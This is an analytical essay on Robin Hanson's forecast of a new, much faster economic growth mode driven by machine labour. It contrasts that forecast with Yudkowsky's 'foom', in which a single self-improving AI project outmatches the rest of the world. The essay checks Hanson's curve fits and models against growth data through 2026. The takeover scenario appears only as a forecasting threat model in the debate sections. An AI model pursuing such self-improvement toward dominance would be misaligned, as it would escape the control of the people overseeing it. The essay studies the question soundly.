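# New economic growth modes as the gradualist alternative to a local intelligence explosion

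## What the gradualists of 2008 forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is known in the history of AI forecasting as the gradualist who argued against an intelligence explosion, but in 2008 he argued that the world economy might be close to a sudden acceleration. He divided history into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate set by its dominant way of producing and innovating. Hunting, farming and industry were each such a mode, and each grew far faster than the one before. Hanson expected the next growth-mode transition, the switch of the whole economy to a much faster mode, to follow the same pattern. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he forecast that the world economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling in between a week and a month. He suggested that the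 cause could be machines able to do most of the mental work that people do.

Hanson got that name from a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had helped to found. Most of the argument took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared (Haggstrom 2013). MIRI later gathered the posts into a 730-page e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a local intelligence explosion, in which one AI project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources improves itself until it outmatches everyone else combined. Both men thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that hardly any earlier development would compare with it. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was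 to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the odds below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put them above 10%.

Later accounts recast this as a dispute over whether the change would be slow or fast. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed the posts as they appeared, wrote that Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with various people improving various technologies over "decades or centuries", while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), had earlier sided with Hanson on the ground that any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". Caplan is right about decentralization, and Alexander is right that Hanson expected many inventors and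 no single decisive one. But Hanson did not forecast that the next transition would take decades or centuries, as the earlier ones had.

### Doubling times

World product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in 2008. Since 1950 it has grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage every year. A convenient measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Over a period t, a quantity with doubling time T multiplies by 2^(t/T).

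| Doubling time | One year multiplies output by | $50 trillion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 years (Hanson's figure for farming) | 1.0008 | $50.04 trillion |
| 15 years (his figure for industry) | 1.047 | $52.4 trillion |
| 1 year | 2 | $100 trillion |
| 1 month | 4,096 | about $205,000 trillion |

Alexander, writing 14 years later, put the current doubling time closer to 25 years, or growth of about 2.8% a year. The current rate matters much less than the forecast one. If output doubled every week, it would grow by a factor of 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion, in a year, which is more than any planet could supply. Hanson allowed that growth might reach ultimate limits within a few years of the speed-up, and on these figures it would have to. By his count, the hunting, farming and industrial economies had each doubled only seven to ten times. Ten doublings at the new pace would take between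 ten weeks and ten months.

The transition itself would also be short. Hanson estimated that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which is twenty doublings, or about one every five weeks. If the transition were more like the one to farming, it would be even faster.

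Hanson's forecast does use the word "gradual", but qualifies it with "in power-law terms", which largely explains the misreading. He measured the length of a transition relative to the doubling time of the growth mode it interrupts. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, which was quick for an economy that needed about 900 years to double. At the same ratio, the next transition would take less than 15 years. In Alexander's summary, Hanson instead expects it to take centuries, as the Industrial Revolution did.

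Hanson's other statements are hard to reconcile with the slow reading. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), a blog post from some months before the main debate, he gave the transition a few years at most and said that earlier ones had come with little warning. Near the end of the debate he spoke of a global growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between five or six days and just under two months. He had not softened the forecast by 2015, when he wrote in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that the world economy would, in less than a decade, start doubling every month or faster. Yudkowsky never thought Hanson was forecasting slow change. He described Hanson's future as an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years, and complained that so little else about it seemed to differ from the present.

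Hanson was tentative about these forecasts. He called his method an outside view, a forecast from the statistics of similar past cases, and he counted perhaps four such cases: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He considered the first two very speculative. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials broke off, Hanson gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that it would not continue roughly as before.

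### Speed and locality

People who discuss these matters now mostly use the term "takeoff". CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, defines takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful than today's and cause major changes in society. That definition doesn't specify whose systems they are. Capability might grow inside one project while everyone else more or less stands still, or across an economy in which thousands of firms buy, copy and improve on one another's work. Either kind of growth could conceivably be fast or slow.

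| | Growth across the economy | Growth inside one project |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** (years or decades) | The industrial economy since 1950, with world product doubling about every 15 years | A company that guards its know-how and pulls ahead of its rivals over decades |
| **Fast** (days to a few years) | Hanson: the whole world economy comes to double every week to month | Yudkowsky: one AI improves itself past the rest of the world |

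The slow, local case, which requires no intelligence explosion, gets the least attention. A commenter on Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested that firms like Google, Apple and Facebook, which keep trade secrets and accumulate knowledge that others lack, might gradually pull ahead of everyone else if the authorities let them.

Alexander's summary puts Hanson in the top left of the table, but he belongs in the cell directly below. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over locality, which the columns represent. They also disagreed about speed. Hanson read Yudkowsky as guessing that an AI could go from unnoticed to world-dominating within a few weeks, and thought this much faster than anything the historical trends suggested. But in the post where he tried to wrap up the debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He could picture an AI sector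 growing very quickly, but found it hard to picture one project getting far ahead of the others in it.

Yudkowsky drew the line in the same place. He wrote that his core argument did not require the explosion to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard-of. In June 2011 the two held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger part of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but there were twenty fewer votes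 in the second count, so the result settles very little.

Speed does affect locality. Suppose a firm is one year ahead of its nearest rival and both grow at the same rate as the economy. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the leader's output is about 5% larger than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's output is 4,096 times larger. This is a problem for Hanson, who argued that the leader in a race to build whole brain emulations (computer models of particular scanned brains that behave as those brains would) could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Much of that year would presumably fall before the economy had sped up, so the leader's advantage would be smaller than a factor of 4,096. Hanson had also suggested, in *Outside View of Singularity*, that leads might shrink as growth quickens, so that a first mover's advantage lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time.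 If so, a head start gives no more advantage in a fast mode than in a slow one. That conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

He expected the gains to be uneven. He thought the owners of the first cheap emulations might make trillions, and that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He called the likely inequality moderate, meaning well short of an AI in a basement taking over the world.

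Alexander ties warning time to the number of actors. In a slow takeoff, as he describes it, people have time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, and many competitors shape the outcome. In a fast one, he says, there is little warning, and whoever has the first AI controls the process. Hanson's scenario combines many competitors and no one in control with a few years' warning at most. Plans that assume a single runaway laboratory or decades of adjustment would not suit it.

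According to Alexander, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over the gradualist case. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Hanson's forecast might fail this test. If the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to one within three years, output will have doubled over four years first only if the acceleration starts early enough in those three. A transition as abrupt as the one to farming would probably fail the test.

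Christiano also describes AI as a further step in the hyperbolic growth already under way, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If he is right, Hanson's separate modes are stretches of a single, continuously accelerating curve. Others doubt that growth will leave its ordinary range at all, because of weak links, which are tasks that nobody can yet speed up and that limit output however fast the other tasks become. An economy with enough weak links could contain machines as capable as any that Hanson or Yudkowsky had in mind and still take decades to double.

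## How Hanson fitted history as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson's forecast of weekly or monthly doubling comes from a short paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised until late 2000. He looked for a simple formula that would reproduce an estimate of world product over two million years, then worked out what would follow if the pattern in the formula repeated once more. The forecast changes enormously with some of the choices he made and hardly at all with others.

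### Two million years of world product

No one kept accounts of world product before the last century or two, so Hanson started from a reconstruction by the economist J. Bradford De Long. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long multiplied population by income per person at each date. He took population figures from earlier scholars, who estimated about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 6 billion at the end of the twentieth century. For income since 1820, he used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

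For earlier dates, De Long had to infer income from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. He read this as a Malthusian relation, in which population grows faster the further people live above subsistence, and used it to estimate earlier incomes. Ancient populations grew very slowly, so he inferred that ancient incomes were barely above subsistence. For the year 1, he estimated income at $109 per person in 1990 dollars, which gave a world product of $18.5 billion. When he reposted the paper in 2014 on the website of Equitable Growth, a research organisation, he admitted that "we can make data up out of thin air" this way. He also pointed to the short skeletons of preindustrial people, which suggest the same poverty.

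De Long also adjusted for the benefit of new kinds of goods, which Maddison had not counted when he valued past goods at recent prices. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. He therefore added an extra fourfold rise in output per person since 1800, a figure he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over those two centuries. In De Long's preferred series, which includes the adjustment, world product grows 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, compared with 19-fold without it. Hanson used the preferred series, so comparisons between his curves and official statistics have to allow for the difference.

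Hanson changed only De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 article and which he thought speculative. He replaced the three figures with two newer ones, about ten thousand people at 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million at 750,000 BC. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, later judged the new figures no more reliable than the old. The choice makes little difference to the speed of the hunting mode. Growing from ten thousand people to four million over two million years takes 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. Starting from the earliest of the old figures, 125,000 people at one million BC, gives five doublings of about 200,000 years each.

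Hanson had 54 estimates of world product, each expressed as the number of people that output could have supported at subsistence. Only two fall in the first 1.99 million years, while more than twenty of De Long's dates fall after 1600.

### Two formulas

Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials, which treats world product as the total of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing quantity starts out negligible and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. He chose the growth rates and starting sizes that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that a 10% miss counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

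Those percentages are presumably errors in the logarithm of world product, since the errors in world product itself must have been larger. De Long's series falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300, so a curve that only rises must miss at least one of those dates by about a tenth. Hanson attributed the main errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which neither of his formulas models. The comparison also favours his model somewhat, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a simple hyperbola. Roodman has since fitted more flexible accelerating curves.

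One of the four exponentials had a doubling time of 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could find no period of history to match it. He concluded that it only smoothed the transition from farming to industry, which a plain sum of exponentials makes too abrupt. Dropping it made the fit visibly worse.

He therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, a formula economists usually apply to inputs such as labour and machinery. Here it joined two growing sectors, with one parameter, the power, setting how sharply the total switches from one to the other. Three exponentials were now enough. The average error was 1.7%, the total squared error fell by 8.5%, and the number of adjustable parameters stayed at eight.

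| Mode | Sum: doubling time | Sum: largest from | CES: doubling time | CES: largest from | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The two versions give similar results for hunting and farming but different ones for the present. In the sum, the industrial economy has a doubling time of 15 years, and the transition to it ended long ago. In the CES version, its true doubling time is 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year, and the world is only about halfway through the transition. Hanson preferred the CES version, which produced his most startling numbers.

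### What the power does

Let x be the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one. The CES combination of the two is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a is the power. If a is 1, this is the plain sum x + y. If a is very large, Y is simply whichever of x and y is larger, and the switch from one to the other is instantaneous.

To see what happens in between, suppose that x grows at the constant rate g and y at the faster constant rate h. Taking the logarithm of Y and differentiating with respect to time gives

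growth rate of Y = (1 − w) × g + w × h, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Total growth is thus a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight w climbs from nearly zero to nearly one. As a approaches zero, both weights approach one half and stay there, so that the transition never ends. (Hanson writes that the two growth rates add up in this case. By the formula they average, though he is right that the switch becomes infinitely slow.)

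The length of a transition depends on how fast the ratio of the two weights, w/(1 − w), grows. This ratio equals (y/x)^a and grows exponentially at the rate a(h − g). For w to go from 10% to 90%, the ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln 81 / [a(h − g)] years. When the new mode grows much faster than the old, this is about 6.34 doubling times of the new mode, divided by a.

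| Transition | New doubling time | Power | New mode's weight goes from 10% to 90% in | Share of the old doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 909 years | 2.4 | about 2,400 years | 1% |
| Farming to industry | 6.3 years | 0.094 | about 430 years | 47% |
| Industry to the next mode | 2.3 weeks | 0.094 (assumed) | about 3 years | 48% |

The switch to farming was thus very sharp by the standards of the hunting economy, and the switch to industry was much gentler. Hanson thinks farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming, he says, helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms. For the next transition he used the power from the industrial transition. If he had used the farming transition's power of 2.4 instead, a mode that doubles in 2.3 weeks would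 take over in about six weeks.

When Hanson announced a revised draft on a mailing list in March 2000, the programmer Hal Finney asked whether farming could still be producing more than industry, since the model had industry overtaking it only in 2019 (2020 in the later draft). Finney also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson (2000) replied to the second point that growth halfway through a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so the model implies a 15-year doubling time over the past half century. This is about right, since the published parameters give a doubling time of 16 years for 1950 to 2000 and De Long's preferred series gives 15.

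On the first point Hanson promised to look at the data, and in the later draft he suggested counting much of the non-farm economy as part of the old mode. It is probably better not to think of x and y as sectors. When they are equal, the formula makes the total 2^(1/a) times as large as either. For farming and hunting this is 1.33, less than the 2 of a plain sum, which suits two ways of life that interfere with each other. For industry and farming it is about 1,600, and no statistician could divide an economy into two equal parts whose total is that much larger than either. The small power is there to make the curve bend slowly, and the economic interpretation came afterwards.

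### Why growth might come in modes

A good fit does not explain why the growth rate should stay constant for thousands of years and then jump. Hanson addressed the constancy in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that even a big improvement to one part of a large system usually does little for the whole. The world economy has more parts than any other human system, so its progress should be the smoothest. Innovators also use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. This plausibly explains why growth is smooth, but it explains less well why the rate stays constant, because that requires the two effects to cancel almost exactly for a very long time.

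Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that every mode has been present from the start. As Roodman puts it, the growth processes behind all the later revolutions would already have been at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but too small to notice, which would explain why the economy did not grow faster earlier. The arithmetic rules this out, because if the exponential that doubles every 15 years is extended backwards from 1903, its output falls below one person's subsistence by about 1400.

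Hanson's preferred explanation is a minimum scale. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or a larger economy might make more attempts at a new mode and so be more likely to find one. Either version gives him a reason to measure the wait for the next transition in doublings of world product instead of years.

He also looked for signs of the industrial mode before it took over. If a new mode grows at its own fast rate from the beginning, something in the old economy should already have been doubling every 6 to 15 years. The number of scientific journals fits quite well, having doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson took this as a weak hint that the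 essential novelty of industry was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. He acknowledged that this is a weak way to spot the next mode, because many things grow faster than the economy for a while and almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. His candidate for an exception was computing, whose hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades.

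### The speed of the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would grow faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. He got two such ratios from world product and a third from the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million. He justified using brain size, which is not a kind of output, by arguing that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for human-sized brains.

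| Transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time, from a base of 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the choice of formula. His other formula fits the same data almost equally well, and the squared errors differ by only 8.5%. Instead of a forecast of about two weeks, it gave him doubling times of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The range is this wide because of the unnamed 58-year mode, which splits the transition from farming to industry into a 15-fold speed-up and a fourfold one. If a fourfold speed-up counts as a precedent, the next one could be fourfold too.

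Hanson's forecast changed with the model. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) said that within about 50 years the economy might start doubling every one month to four years. It put the current doubling time at 15 years, so Hanson was probably using the plain sum. In March 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) described farming as a substitute for hunting and industry as a complement to farming, which is the language of the CES version. The predicted doubling time was now "measured in weeks, not years". The abstract of the final version shortened it to days, but said the data now only "weakly" suggested this. Hanson also softened the conclusion. The May 2000 draft said the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century, while the finished paper said it "could see" one, in a passage that the writer Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical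 economic growth*.

In a 2004 essay, which Finney (2004) forwarded to another mailing list under the title *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. That follows from a base of about six years and speed-ups of 150- to 300-fold. The better-known range of a week to a month, from his 2008 article, does not follow from the article's own figures. Hanson wrote there that past transitions sped growth up by between 60 and 250 times. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A range of about a week to about a month requires the six-year doubling time of the CES version, which the article never mentions.

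Even then the numbers are inconsistent, because the 60-fold speed-up comes from dividing 900 years by 15. If industry's real doubling time is six years, the speed-up should be about 150-fold, as Hanson had estimated four years earlier. A consistent estimate of the next mode's doubling time is therefore either one to two weeks on the CES version or three weeks to three months on the plain reading of the record. Both are astonishingly short, so the difference hardly matters for whether to take the idea seriously, but it does matter for how precise the method can be.

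### The date

Hanson was less confident about timing, which is reasonable given his estimates. One of the two assumptions he tried was that each mode multiplies world product by a similar factor before the next arrives. In the CES version, world product doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming, and industry had already passed 9.2 doublings by 2000. On this assumption, the next mode was overdue.

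The other assumption was that each mode doubles a similar number of times while it is the larger part. Farming was the larger part from 4856 BC to 2020, which is about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. The same number of 6.3-year doublings takes industry from 2020 to about 2067.

| Version and assumption | Dates from past economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, similar growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
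| CES, similar growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, similar number of the mode's own doublings | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The ten dates run from 1963 to 2162, and three had passed before Hanson published them. He reasonably summarized this range as "within the next century" in 2000 and as within about seventy years in 2004, but a forecast this loose will be hard to refute in its first readers' lifetimes.

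In his 2008 article, Hanson estimated that the next growth mode was either already overdue or, if industry lasts through 16 doublings as brain growth did, due by around 2075. The 2075 date also relies on the CES version. Hanson counted ten industrial doublings up to 2008. Six more at 15 years each would last until 2098, so a date of 2075 requires the economy to keep speeding up.

### What the transition would look like from inside

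In the 2004 essay Hanson worked through a gentle transition year by year. He supposed that the world economy was growing at 6% in 2039 and 2040, with ordinary fluctuations of half a percentage point. Growth would rise in 2041 by no more than such a fluctuation, reach a noticeable 8% in 2042, and then climb to 14%, 50%, 150% and, in 2046, 500%. In the paper he had calculated that within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode would multiply the economy by a larger factor than all growth since two million BC.

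Hanson's accounts of how abrupt the transitions are vary. In his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, he wrote that past transitions cut the doubling time by a factor of more than 150 within a quarter of a previous doubling time. In the CES version, the industrial transition takes nearly half of a previous doubling time and ends in the twenty-third century. Hanson worried that people who live on their wages might wait for proof and then have no time to arrange another source of income.

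Finney asked how some computer technology could now quickly push the world economy into very high growth. Yet Hanson had concluded in an earlier essay that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to have such an effect. Curve-fitting cannot answer Finney's question, because a growth rate does not show what caused the growth.

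### Testing the model

Hanson tested both formulas by refitting them using only the data up to 1900 and projecting how much world product would grow by 2000. The plain sum gave 35-fold growth and the CES version 22-fold. The actual figure, in De Long's preferred series, was 37-fold.

The plain sum's result is impressive, though Hanson chose a four-term formula knowing how the twentieth century turned out. The CES version did much worse, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060. But it put industry's final doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method predicts speeds better than dates, and he still preferred the CES version.

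In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposed testing his model against archaeology. He wrote that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many scholars had believed in a sudden creative revolution about 50,000 years ago. Hanson welcomed reports that hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already resembled much later ones.

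This evidence counts against a sudden revolution and supports a gradual transition to farming. But the published CES fit has a sharp transition, with farming's weight practically zero 100,000 years ago and not passing 10% until around 6000 BC. Gradual change over tens of thousands of years would also be consistent with a history without separate growth modes.

The years since 2000 are a better test of the formulas, because no one could have tuned them to fit those years. In the CES version, the new mode's weight reaches 50% in 2020 and 51.5% in 2026, so predicted growth rises from 5.1% in 2000 to 5.9% in 2026. The plain sum predicts steady growth of about 4.7%.

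Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund, in the *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), projected growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027. The Australian Industry Group (2026) reports that the IMF's July projections were 3.0% and 3.4%. War in the Middle East has slowed growth a little, but not enough to explain the gap between these figures and the CES version. According to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), growth in 2025 was an estimated 3.4%, and the IMF would have forecast the same for 2026 without the conflict.

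Official statistics leave out De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, so a fair comparison adds it back.

| | CES version | Plain sum | Official figures | Official figures plus 0.7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World product in 2019 as a multiple of 2000 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Growth in 2026 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 3.0–3.1% | 3.7–3.8% |

The CES version clearly fails this test. It could be right only if official statistics miss nearly three percentage points of growth a year, about four times De Long's generous allowance. It also predicts rising growth, whereas growth has, if anything, fallen. Even with a later midpoint for the transition, as in the fit to 1900, there would be no sign of an economy heading towards growth of 11.6% a year. The plain sum does better, as it did for the twentieth century. It nearly matches the adjusted figures up to 2019 and is about one percentage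 point too high for 2026.

So the formula that gives a doubling time of two weeks has now twice done worse than the one that allows anything up to four years. This weakens the precise forecast much more than the general idea. If the industrial economy doubles about every 18 years, as the adjusted figures for 2026 suggest, it grows about 50 times as fast as the farming economy did, and farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting. A speed-up between those two would then make the world economy double every one to four months. The wait would also be longer. On Hanson's comparison with brain growth, six more doublings from 2008 would last until about 2116.

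## Why machine labour might start the next growth mode

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had already set a demanding standard for any technology that might cause the speed-up Finney asked about. It treated growth as a market in which technology supplies investment projects and savers supply the money. Investors race to start promising projects first, and the race uses up most of any return above the market rate. An invention that makes a moderate number of projects very profitable may therefore leave growth unchanged. To speed up the whole economy, an invention has to raise the return on the worst project investors still fund, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once.

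With his standard figure for people's aversion to risk, his equations reduce to one line:

growth of the economy = σ × (p − n) / (1 − σ)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and n is population growth, 1.4% a year when Hanson wrote. The remaining term, σ, is the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of the return that investors keep. He estimated σ at 13% in 1750 and 68% in 1995, which gives growth of 3.4% for 1995. At 90% the formula gives 14%, and at 99% about 160%. On the historical trend, σ would approach 100% in about 2150. A single technology might speed this up, but the need for other inputs would limit its effect. Even free electricity would make little difference at first, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

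In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he suggested that machine labour could start the next growth mode. He pointed out that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich country's economy. Radical nanotechnology would cut the cost of factory equipment, but manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. If manufacturing became free and its resources moved elsewhere, the rest of the economy would get a one-time boost of about a ninth. Wages, by contrast, take about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since corporate profits largely reward entrepreneurs' earlier efforts. Nearly every investment project also needs human time and attention, so a cheap substitute for human labour could plausibly meet the standard he had set ten years before.

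### The landscape of tasks

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. To explain why that might change, Hanson pictured all the tasks in the economy as a landscape where height measures how much better people are than machines at each task. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. An ocean covers the tasks that machines do better than people, and along the shore the two do equally well. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the water rises to cover more tasks.

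Better machines affect wages in two ways. They take over some tasks, which lowers the pay of the people who did them. But most tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable, so better machines also raise the pay of people whose tasks machines can't yet do. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands lost income while machinists and designers gained it. Hanson thought the gains had outweighed the losses so far.

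He saw no reason why this had to continue. The landscape might contain a wide plateau, meaning a large number of jobs for which machines are almost good enough. A small further rise in the water would then flood them all at about the same time. A few peaks might remain above water, because some rich people would still want human servants and entertainers, and wages for those jobs could rise. If the water covered everything, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. The wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy, so even a small holding could support someone comfortably.

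### Three reasons for faster growth

Once machines can do a wide range of the jobs that now need people, the economy can make workers instead of waiting for them to grow up. Hanson thought that being able to make and retire machine workers as needed could easily double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would also begin to fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computing itself would improve faster.

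None of this requires an AI that redesigns itself or exceeds human intelligence. Even if no machine ever became more capable than an ordinary accountant or engineer, growth would still speed up because the economy could make such workers in any number, ever more cheaply. This is the main difference from Yudkowsky's account, in which an AI drives the acceleration by improving its own design. Later theoretical work by the economists Trammell and Korinek supports Hanson on this point. They find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would make this change happen faster but might not be enough to cause it alone.

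### From 4.3% to 45% a year

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had earlier put numbers on the argument, using a standard growth model with as few changes as possible. Output Y depends on labour L, ordinary computers M, all other capital K (including education) and the general level of technology A:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Machine intelligence enters the model through L, which counts human workers plus any machines able to replace them. Nobody builds such machines while computers are expensive. Once computers are cheap enough to make these machines profitable, investors build them until a machine worker earns the same return as an ordinary computer.

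He chose assumptions he considered conservative. The exponents add to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% and computer prices halve every two years, regardless of how fast the economy grows. But some simplifications favour fast growth, since capital never wears out and new capital is ready for use immediately.

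The steady growth rate is then

growth = (a + α′h + γ′c) / (1 − β − γ′)

where a is the growth of technology, h the growth of population and c the rate at which computer prices fall, about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Before machine intelligence, α′ and γ′ are simply α and γ. Afterwards, labour behaves like another kind of computer, so its 0.25 moves from α′ to γ′.

| | Before machine intelligence | After |
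|---|---|---|
| α′ (human labour) | 0.25 | 0 |
| γ′ (computers, including machine workers) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

Nearly all of this jump depends on the falling price of computers, the second of Hanson's three reasons. If prices stopped falling, the formula would give growth of about 4.3% even after the switch. If they halved every four years instead of every two, it would give about 25%. The ability to make workers quickly adds little by itself in this model, because Hanson assumed diminishing returns.

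The result is also sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised them all by 20%, and lowered the growth of technology to keep the starting point the same, the new doubling time fell to less than six months. When he kept some jobs exclusively human, by letting α′ fall to 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time rose to 27 months.

Hanson's most dramatic variant adds the third reason by letting technology and computer prices improve with experience, so faster growth brings faster improvement. He set the strength of this learning to reproduce the 16-year doubling time, then moved α′ from 0.25 to 0.241, as if machines had taken over less than 4% of labour's role. The doubling time fell to 13 months, whereas the same change in the basic model only shortens it to 14 years. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. The denominator is so close to zero here that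 rounding the inputs differently changes the doubling time by months, so the variant is more useful for showing instability than for predicting a speed.

In the basic model, wages rise with output per person until machine workers are worth building. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital. Hanson also replaced the sudden switch with a range of jobs that computers take over one after another. If people's advantage over computers were three times as large at the 75th percentile of that range as at the 25th, machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year in the meantime.

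All of these doubling times are months or longer. The forecast of weeks comes from extrapolating past growth modes, and the model of machine labour does not independently produce it. In the paper, Hanson compared his model's doubling time of 18 months with the 1998 version of the historical projection, whose median forecast was that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years in about 2025. The two methods agreed quite well until the CES version cut the historical forecast to a doubling time about forty times shorter than the growth model's. The 1998 projection also got the date wrong, since growth in 2025 was ordinary.

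### How fast machines could build machines

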